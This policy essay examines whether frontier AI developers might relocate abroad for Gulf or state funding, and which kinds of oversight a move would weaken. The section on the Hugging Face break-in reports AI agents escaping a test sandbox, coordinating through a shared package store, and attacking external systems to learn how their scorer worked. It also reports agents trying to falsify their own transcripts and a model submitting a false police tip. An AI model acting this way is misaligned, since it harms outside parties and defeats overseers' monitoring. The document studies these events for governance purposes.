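Amodei did not think the line would be easy to hold. Investors who might pay for the next round have "some soft power", he wrote, because the company will not want to disappoint them. He worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without agreeing to other things. He proposed seeing how much it could raise without agreeing to them ("likely still many billions"), then holding firm if the investors asked. How well that works depends on the developer's other funding options. A company with several willing funders can refuse one funder's request, but founders with eight months of money and a single offer would find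 that very hard.

In a section of the memo headed "Erosion of Standards", he explained that Anthropic had pushed for a ban on big data centres in the Middle East because, without a central authority to block them, firms would gain an advantage by getting ever closer to the region's governments. He called this a race to the bottom. The push had failed, and the typical rival now seemed content to put its largest training runs in the Emirates or Saudi Arabia. He argued that Anthropic had to make up some of the disadvantage "while remaining less objectionable".

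Amodei expected accusations of hypocrisy and replied that a company can consistently want a rule against something and still do it reluctantly once the rule has failed and everyone else is doing it. He is right that this is consistent, just as a person may campaign for a higher tax without paying it voluntarily in the meantime. But the same reasoning would also justify a training cluster in the Gulf, since by his own account most rivals had accepted those too. He stops short of that because he judges clusters to be much more dangerous than shareholders, and that judgement doesn't depend on what competitors do.

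The benefit he claimed is also relative. He feared that Anthropic would fall behind companies with more money, not that its research would stop. If every developer raises Gulf capital to keep up with the others, they will all spend more and probably all move faster, but none will improve its position relative to the rest.

### What Anthropic raised, and where

The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, and MGX, a state-owned investment firm in Abu Dhabi, was among the leaders of its $30 billion round in February 2026. Anthropic did not announce how much either fund invested, so it is unclear whether the Gulf's share came to the "many billions" Amodei had hoped for. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026), The Intercept describes Abu Dhabi as a part-owner of Anthropic and asks how that fits with the company's warnings about repressive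 regimes. Anthropic took the money without moving its legal seat or main offices out of the United States.

Anthropic's need for Gulf money has since become much less clear. Another round raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts Backers in Focus as Key Terms Remain Open* (2026). The company filed to go public in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion. That unspent cash is more than Amodei's minimum estimate for the whole Middle East.

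That cash is smaller than the company's future commitments. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for compute and infrastructure in the same filing, and Mowshowitz puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. At the third-quarter rate of spending, $131 billion would pay for more than three years of compute. But Epoch finds that this spending has been growing fourfold a year, and if that growth continued, the money would last about fifteen months, not counting revenue.

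Anthropic has also borrowed heavily for computers in America, which shows that a developer can get capital without going to a foreign government. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind those plans.

The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for AI chips designed by Google. A company created for the purpose borrows the money from investment funds and banks, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go toward repaying the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips. Broadcom, a supplier that profits when more of these systems are installed, has also promised to cover much of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the debt with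 Broadcom's support and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without it. The lenders of that $4.5 billion are also repaid last, so Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference in rates.

A further $15.2 billion went into data centres at five sites. The developers borrowed against future rent from Fluidstack, which supplies the finished capacity to Anthropic, and Google agreed to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack defaults.

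These suppliers and lenders also have some power over Anthropic. Broadcom, for example, can take over the lease after a default. But they are commercial creditors who must enforce their claims through contracts and courts, and none of them asked Anthropic to leave the country.

Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. But The Information, in an article on a panel with executives from three companies that rent out AI computers, calls capital the primary bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive of up to $50 billion per gigawatt and a possible total of almost $7 trillion by 2030. Both may be right, because investors can be eager to lend to a few leading developers but unable to fund everything the industry wants to build.

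In July 2025, Amodei claimed that staying at the frontier would be much harder without Gulf money. Given what he could have known then, this was a reasonable fear, but later events did not bear it out very well. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026, to over $47 billion, and lenders are willing to finance companies that grow that fast. But Anthropic's experience offers little reassurance to a developer with no revenue and no supplier willing to guarantee its debts.

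### Two researchers who did move

Song-Chun Zhu and Eric Xing each left a senior post at an American university for a government-backed institute. Neither brought a frontier AI company with him, so their cases show what generous funding does for a researcher's programme rather than for a leading developer.

Zhu, an expert in computer vision, left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 after 28 years in the United States. He became the founding director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which has city government support and close ties to Peking and Tsinghua universities. US federal agencies had already given his projects tens of millions of dollars, but the new institute offered him a large organisation devoted to his own approach. Zhu doubts that models trained on huge amounts of text will lead to general intelligence. He argues for "small data, big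 task", meaning systems that learn from few examples and act on their own goals and values.

The institute's best-known result is Tong Tong, a virtual girl who moves around a simulated home and tidies up or comforts people without instructions. Her makers presented her in 2024 as comparable to a child of three or four. Goertzel had wanted to build something similar with his $25 million. But a demonstration in a simulated home is weak evidence of general ability, and progress in the most capable AI systems has meanwhile come through the large models that Zhu considers a dead end.

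Xing, a machine learning specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, became president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi in 2021. The government had founded it two years earlier as a graduate university for AI, and it gives its students full scholarships. Xing could build a faculty almost from scratch, and the university soon ranked high worldwide for its number of AI publications.

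The university has also built models, including Jais, a model for Arabic that it released with local and American partners in 2023. It has trained other models from scratch and published their data and code. K2 Think, its 2025 reasoning model, was built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and researchers at ETH Zurich disputed the tests its makers had used to support their claims about it. Even with Abu Dhabi's money, the university saw a reason to put researchers in California, and it opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley that same year.

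The money bought Zhu and Xing staff, students and independence from the grant cycle that De Garis had complained about. It also let Zhu pursue an unfashionable idea at a scale few universities would pay for. Neither institute has produced a model that competes with the best from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, though nobody knows what the two men would have done had they stayed.

### When the host has money but not enough chips

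A developer that moved to China today would find plenty of electricity and a government keen to support AI. It would have much more trouble getting chips, because American export controls, which limit the sale or sharing of technology abroad, keep the best chips out of Chinese data centres and hold back the country's own chip industry.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of one of the largest AI sites in China, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, then worked out how much heat the units could remove and, from that, how much computing equipment the buildings could hold. They used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used to compare computing capacity,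 with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

Part of the shortfall comes from the chips. Huawei's 910C, the main chip at Horinger, does about three-quarters of the work of an H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 do about two and a half times as much as an H100. As a result, a dollar also buys less compute at Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI puts the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion for roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. These central figures suggest that a dollar buys over a third less compute at Horinger, but the range around the Horinger estimate is wide enough that the true gap could be much larger or could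 vanish.

A larger budget would not solve the problem quickly, since Huawei cannot make enough chips for its existing customers. It shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because demand inside China exceeded its supply, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, partly because of a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China itself will supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

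Epoch expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still far less than Colossus 2 has now. De Garis's experience in China is therefore a misleading precedent for a frontier developer today, because the equipment he needed was cheap and available on the open market, so his hosts only had to pay for it.

Despite all this, the best Chinese models are only some months behind the leading American ones, which shows that good researchers can partly make up for scarce compute. But a frontier developer that moved to China for the funding would give up easier access to chips in return for money that it would mainly need for buying chips.

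### How much a delay costs

If a developer can raise the money at home, but more slowly, whether it should move depends on how much the delay would harm its progress. A recent decision by Anthropic has prompted some estimates of that harm.

In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for laws to slow the most dangerous stretch of AI development and described steps Anthropic was taking by itself. One was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a race in which American companies are rarely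 more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran the delay through its model of AI progress and got a much smaller number. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small mainly because research and development continue in the meantime. Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments and improving their methods with existing models, then use what they have learned when the run starts in January.

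Amodei's description and Lifland's estimate can both be right because they concern different things. A company that releases its model six weeks late may lose customers and prestige to a rival even if the delay hardly changes when someone first builds a dangerous system.

Another kind of delay would slow progress much more. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The wait recurs with every new model and holds back the tool that speeds up the research. The effect is still moderate because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

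These are outputs of a single forecasting model, and nobody has yet been able to check them against events. If they are roughly right, a funding round that takes six weeks longer at home is probably less likely to lose a developer the race than it fears, as long as it can pay its researchers and run experiments while it waits. A developer would gain more speed by leaving if a home-state rule delayed its use of every new model.

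The estimate does not show that funding makes little difference, because Anthropic kept its staff, chips and experiment budget during the six weeks, and a project that runs out of money loses all of these. Webmind closed in 2001, and Goertzel was still short of programmers nine years later. If the founders with eight months of funding really have no other offer, they could lose years of work by refusing the foreign one.

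## Which kinds of oversight does a project lose when it moves?

Moving an AI project can weaken or end oversight that depends on where the company is legally based, where its staff live or where its computers are. Some laws depend instead on where a developer's customers are, so a company that moves from San Francisco to Abu Dhabi but keeps selling in Europe still has to obey the European ones.

### Laws that follow the customers

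The European Union's AI Act covers any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever it is based, as the law firm Cooley explains. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have had to document their models. Providers of the largest ones must also assess severe risks and report serious incidents. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments in 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left these duties in place, according to the National Law Review.

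The EU could not enforce these rules for the first year. Its AI Office gained that power on 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's revenue rate in May 2026, 3% would be about $1.4 billion. The Omnibus also gave the Office powers much like a competition regulator's over some systems built on these models, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. These powers include inspections and recurring penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

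A developer that moved but kept selling in the EU would have the same duties as before. It would need a representative inside the Union, and the European Commission could order its model off the market. The threat of losing European customers would probably matter more than a fine, which would be harder to collect if the company kept no money in Europe, since courts generally refuse to enforce a foreign government's fines.

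California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers that have trained a very large model and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. They must also send that office confidential summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in using their models internally, according to the official digest on CalMatters Digital Democracy. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

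AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* notes that SB 53 may apply beyond California's borders. A developer that moved to Singapore but kept its Californian subscribers would therefore probably still have to comply, though no court has ruled on this. To enforce the law, the attorney general would have to sue in California and collect from whatever the company still owned or earned in the United States. A $1 million penalty would be small for a frontier developer, since Anthropic has recently spent that much on compute about every 13 minutes.

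New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A company that trained its model abroad and offered it to New Yorkers would therefore still have to comply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them. Lawmakers have brought the act's revenue threshold and penalties closer to California's. New York, like California, could collect a penalty only if the company had assets or income within reach of American courts.

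All three laws depend heavily on what developers report about themselves. An official from Brussels can't inspect a data centre in Abu Dhabi unless the host allows it, and a false report is harder to detect when investigators can't question the engineers or read the logs.

The laws also lose most of their force if the developer stops selling in those markets. Ten years of guaranteed funding makes that easier, because the project no longer needs customers.

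The founders with eight months of money would have few duties under these statutes at first, even if they stayed, because they have no product to sell in Europe and are far below California's revenue threshold. Most of the oversight they would lose by moving comes from other sources.

### Lawsuits, and the power to get evidence

Liability depends mostly on where the harm occurs. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI under Florida's consumer-protection law, although the company is based in San Francisco and its legal entities are Delaware corporations. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that by November 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI over claims that its chatbot hurts children and gives dangerous advice. Those states could still bring such claims if OpenAI moved abroad and kept its American users.

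Moving the project abroad would make the claims harder to prove. An American court can order people in the United States to testify and can punish a company that destroys records. If the engineers and servers are abroad, the court may need help from the host country's courts, which can refuse. Getty Images had similar trouble with Stability AI, even in Britain's independent courts.

Some legal oversight depends on where an organization has its headquarters. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, and California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object in return for commitments recorded in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California and to give Bonta 21 days' notice before consenting to moving it out of the state.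 Its senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter. The nonprofit's safety committee keeps the authority to halt the release of a model, and OpenAI must notify Bonta before making any material change to that authority. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

The agreement gives Bonta time to go to court before a move, but no veto. OpenAI's promise to stay is also subject to the directors' duties and the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission, which could give the company grounds to leave. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) found that important questions about the safeguards remained unanswered, including how the nonprofit would stay independent.

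The possibility of a move had already figured in the negotiations. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Asianet Newsable, OpenAI had spent months presenting itself as central to California's economy, which subtly hinted at what the state would lose if the company left. Bonta had been prepared to sue. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told him that the company would not leave even if he blocked the restructuring.

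### Employees and reporters

Under SB 53, no frontier developer, whatever its revenue, may stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers or violations of the law, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Another firm, Steptoe, says these employees can report to the attorney general or a federal authority, and can sue if the company retaliates.

This protection is most useful to someone who lives where the courts will enforce it. An engineer who moves to the host state might formally keep a claim in California, but the right to sue there will not prevent an arrest if the host state treats the disclosure as a crime against a national project.

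Employees can also put pressure on a project without telling outsiders anything, by refusing a task or threatening to resign. An AI engineer in San Francisco can often join a rival without moving house. Where a foreigner's residence permit depends on the job, however, resigning may mean taking children out of school and leaving the country, so managers have less reason to fear a walkout.

The move may also change who works on the project, since some staff will refuse to go, as Goertzel expected some of his would. If the people most uneasy about the host or the project are the most likely to stay behind, the team would also lose some of its best internal critics.

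A host state can make sources afraid to talk to foreign newspapers, even though it can't stop those newspapers from writing about a project. WIRED could report Amodei's views on Gulf money because it obtained an internal message, and people are less likely to share such messages in a country that imprisons leakers. Moving the staff does far more damage to press scrutiny than moving only the company's legal seat. In the second case, reporters can still talk to most of the same employees where they already live.

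### What came out about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an environment meant to have no route to the open internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, and that about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

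Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it. California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. The reporting requirement covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

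The disclosure led a rival, Anthropic, to begin reviewing its own tests on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. After going through more than 141,000 runs, it found that three of its models had compromised real systems belonging to three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had missed them for about three months.

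OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for six days in all. They received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. With so much material, they had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they often found unreliable. They found that the agents under investigation had researched how to falsify their own transcripts and had succeeded in small ways in about 7% of those examined.

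OpenAI allowed far more than it had to, but it set the terms. It chose the dates the investigation could cover, which left out earlier incidents and a later compromise of its own infrastructure. It could redact anything not already public, though the investigators could signal where important material was missing. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected their judgement calls in drafting.

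This kind of access rests on an invitation, so in law it doesn't depend on where the company is. But after a move, the host country could refuse the investigators visas, stop them from taking records home or make publication dangerous for them. The Decoder reports that soon after OpenAI's disclosure in July, METR had called for companies to log such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper, preferably independent, investigation.

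State officials had more power to demand answers. In August, attorneys general from several states sent the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which told OpenAI to preserve its records. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. On 16 November he sued under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, not SB 53. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up related profits and pay $2,500 for each violation.

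California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored signs that its agents had escaped and then frustrated his investigation. OpenAI nevertheless admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. It had told the public about only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

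Suppose OpenAI had run the same test in a country whose government backed the project and controlled the press. Hugging Face, which was outside that country, would still have detected the attack and could have announced it. It might have traced the attack to OpenAI, but OpenAI could have denied responsibility and the host government could have refused to help investigators.

The message board and the falsified transcripts would probably have stayed secret, because the evidence was in OpenAI's own records. The 80 losses of control would probably have stayed secret too, because no independent prosecutor could have pressed for a count. Anthropic might have had no reason to search its own tests that July. If the agents had attacked only a company inside the host country, or OpenAI's own computers, the outside world might have learned nothing about it.

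### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was working through randomly selected web pages with the task of inventing and carrying out examples of things a user might do there, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it posed as someone with information and submitted a tip. The police system marked the tip as spam.

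Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), more than eleven weeks after the event. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the event "unacceptable", and senior officers met Anthropic's representatives.

The harm was small, but the case is in one way more worrying than the break-in, because nobody outside Anthropic had noticed anything wrong. Security staff at Hugging Face noticed an attack, whereas the police in Philadelphia had little reason to suspect that an AI company had produced one piece of spam. The public found out because Anthropic searched its own records and disclosed what it found. SB 53 is unlikely to have required this, since nobody was hurt.

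The incident would almost certainly never have become public in a state able to suppress the story, because the host would only have had to tell the company to keep quiet. At home, a company that hides such an incident risks it coming out later through an employee or a court case, when the concealment will look worse than the original mistake. It is unclear how much this risk influenced Anthropic, but moving to a country where leaks are rare would remove much of it.

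### When home oversight is thin, slow or hostile

A developer could fairly reply that the oversight it would leave behind is fairly weak. According to a California Assembly analysis, the state's lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 before passing it. The law also exempts incident reports from public-records requests. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome, as described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

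This is a good argument about AI statutes but a weaker one about oversight as a whole. Most of what exposed OpenAI in 2026 came from outside AI law. The victim was free to publish, and prosecutors could use old consumer-protection laws. A developer that moves to a country without that freedom and those laws loses this oversight, however weak SB 53 is.

The complaint that home oversight is slow is stronger. The agents' attack lasted about two and a half days, while California took four months to sue and a judgment may take years, so no court would have stopped the attack in time. If the main danger is a system that does irreparable damage within days, courts and newspapers offer less protection in any country than their defenders might hope. They can still make a developer change its methods after a smaller accident. Since the break-in, OpenAI has said it is isolating its tests better and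 monitoring them more closely.

Governments can also use their power against a developer that is trying to be careful. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government then designated the company a supply-chain risk under more than one law. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and as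 of mid-November the ruling stood.

A developer that wants to keep limits on the use of its models has reason for alarm. Anthropic, which has stayed in a democracy with strong courts, has so far had one win and one loss in them. But moving to a country with weaker oversight would be a poor remedy. The Pentagon could still refuse to buy from the company, and the majority's reasoning would apply at least as easily to a developer under a foreign government's influence. If the new host then demanded the same uses of the model, the developer might have no court where it could win a challenge.

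The table below applies if the developer keeps selling in Europe and the United States and the host state can silence the press and turn investigators away. Each column shows what happens if only one part of the project moves. The table leaves out the home state's powers to restrict the move, such as export controls and exit bans, and the developer's voluntary safeguards.

| Kind of oversight | Legal seat moves | Staff move | Computers move |
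|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, SB 53 and RAISE Act | Survives, but fines may be harder to collect | Survives, but officials can't easily question staff | Survives, but inspections need the host's consent |
| Lawsuits over harm to people at home | Survives, but judgments may be harder to collect | Survives, but testimony is harder to get | Survives, but records may be harder to get |
| Supervision tied to the seat, such as California's agreement with OpenAI | Weakens | Survives, but meetings and evidence are harder to get | Mostly survives |
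| Whistleblower protection | Mostly survives for staff who stay | Mostly lost | Survives for staff who stay |
| Press scrutiny | Mostly survives | Weakens greatly, because sources are at risk | Weakens somewhat, because reporters can't visit the site |
| Access for outside evaluators | Survives if the developer still invites them | Needs the host's permission as well | Survives if the host allows remote access |
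| Pressure from employees | Mostly survives | Weakens greatly where residence depends on the job | Survives, since staff at home can still refuse to start a training run |
| Complaints by victims outside the host state | Survives | Survives | Survives |

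## What has the plan to build frontier AI in the Gulf shown?

American AI companies plan to use data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. These data centres test only one part of moving a project, which is putting its computers abroad. The test involves tens of billions of dollars and, since early 2026, has taken place during a war.

### What the two countries have agreed and built

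In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the American and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would cover 10 square miles and use five gigawatts of power. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42. In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

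The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, one-gigawatt cluster. G42 is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). By 8 December 2026, Khazna, a G42 company, had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site was entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before it goes into service. Khazna was also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, a smaller emirate, according to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026). Almost nineteen months after the announcement, the campus had buildings for 4% of its planned capacity and had not yet begun regular operation.

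Saudi Arabia's projects are at an earlier stage. Most belong to Humain, a company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched in 2025 and that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. In September 2026, Humain and DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre developer, began work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea coast (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). In October, Humain invited bids to build a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh for about $1 billion, with an option to double it (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026).

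Humain also has some customers. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, became the first customer for Humain's campus at Neom, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). An expanded deal with Nvidia would add up to 84 megawatts, of which 50 would go to an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain and Elon Musk's xAI also plan a 500-megawatt site, according to a page by the electronics supplier IBS Electronics, *U.S. Clears Export of 35,000 NVIDIA Blackwell Chips*.

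Saudi Arabia's spending shows its priorities better than the announcements do. In November 2026, a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million would buy chips for about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million would pay for substations, power lines and grid connections for as much as one gigawatt. Saudi Arabia is thus preparing power for up to about forty times as much computing as the loan would buy.

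### Training models or running them

Most of the uses the partners describe involve running AI models, not training them. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants to sell AI services abroad and has said the infrastructure could reach about four billion people. EconoTimes found no explanation of how that figure was reached and no named foreign customers. The Emirati government also aims to use AI agents in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years.

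Stargate UAE cannot have trained a frontier model yet, because its first buildings are still being commissioned, but it may be able to later. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports Humain's estimate that 84 megawatts would power about 27,000 chips. At that ratio, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would power about 64,000 chips, which might have a little under a quarter of the capacity of the Indiana data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic. That would be enough to train a large model, but a developer that wanted to do the largest possible training run would still do it in the United States.

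The strength of the case for the Gulf depends on whether a company is serving users or training models. Users get faster replies when the computers are near them, so a developer has a good technical reason to serve Gulf customers from Abu Dhabi. Training has no users waiting for it and can take place almost anywhere with electricity and chips, so a developer's reasons for training in Abu Dhabi must be about electricity, money or politics.

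### The case for building there

The practical case for building in the Gulf starts with the difficulty of building in the United States. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes grid connections that take years in some parts of the country, slow permits, and shortages of equipment and skilled builders. Local opposition is also growing. Some counties have moratoriums on new data centres, and bipartisan bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing in some states. Gulf governments offer energy, quick permits and subsidies, and their sovereign wealth funds invest in AI infrastructure.

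Capital is the weakest of these reasons for building data centres in the region. Anthropic raised money from Qatari and Emirati funds without building there, and the Emirates has agreed to pay for data centres in America. A developer needs to build in the Gulf only if a fund makes that a condition of its investment, or if the developer wants something else the region has.

Energy is a better reason, since developers want a lot of power soon. But the Gulf's spare power is limited too. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the Emirates' current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). G42 plans to power it with nuclear, solar and gas.

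Supporters also expect the Gulf to build faster. DataVolt, for example, is trying to slash the development time of its $1 billion site at Neom (Martin, 2026, *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*). A government that owns the land, the utility and the builder can avoid many of the disputes that delay American projects. But Brookings notes that the United States has one of the fastest records in the world for getting power to new sites, partly because developers there build their own power plants beside the data centres. In Abu Dhabi, 200 megawatts of buildings have been finished so far in nineteen months, but this doesn't show whether the Gulf builds faster, because a war broke out about halfway through.

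The US government's main argument is that the Gulf states will build AI data centres whoever supplies them, so it is better for them to depend on American chips and companies than on Chinese ones. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said that approving the chip sales would promote "continued American AI dominance and global technological leadership". American companies would also reach customers in Africa and Asia through the Gulf.

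*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) lists the Chinese firms Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent among the cloud providers with data centres in the Middle East. But Huawei has no AI chips to spare for export, so if Washington had refused to supply the Gulf states, they would probably have had to wait years for a Chinese supply of comparable size. The argument therefore supports keeping good relations with the region more strongly than it supports sending the best chips there immediately.

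This argument is also about what a government should do, and it doesn't automatically apply to a developer. The United States may gain if Abu Dhabi buys American technology, but it could do so by selling chips and AI services there. A developer would still have to explain why it should put its most valuable models on the site.

### The case against

The first of four risks Brookings sets out is theft or sabotage. A frontier data centre holds chips, software, training data and model weights in one place. Employees or foreign intelligence services could steal them, damage the equipment, or gain hidden access and tamper with a model. Thieves could carry off and smuggle chips such as Nvidia's H100, though some larger chips are much harder to steal. The weights are at risk even at a site that only runs models for users.

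A related worry is that the Emirates may not have cut its Chinese ties as fully as it promised. When G42 gave up its investments in Chinese technology companies, they went to Lunate, an investment fund that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees, so he still had influence over them. One company's promise gives little assurance when the same people run several, though this transfer does not show that anyone has passed chips or weights to China.

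Host-country law is another of the four risks. Governments can lawfully order companies to hand over data or change how they operate, and Brookings points out that even close allies have laws and intelligence services that do not always serve American interests. In Abu Dhabi, the official in charge of national security also controls the company building the site. If he demanded access, an American operator could refuse and appeal to Washington, but it could not expect much help from a local court or newspaper.

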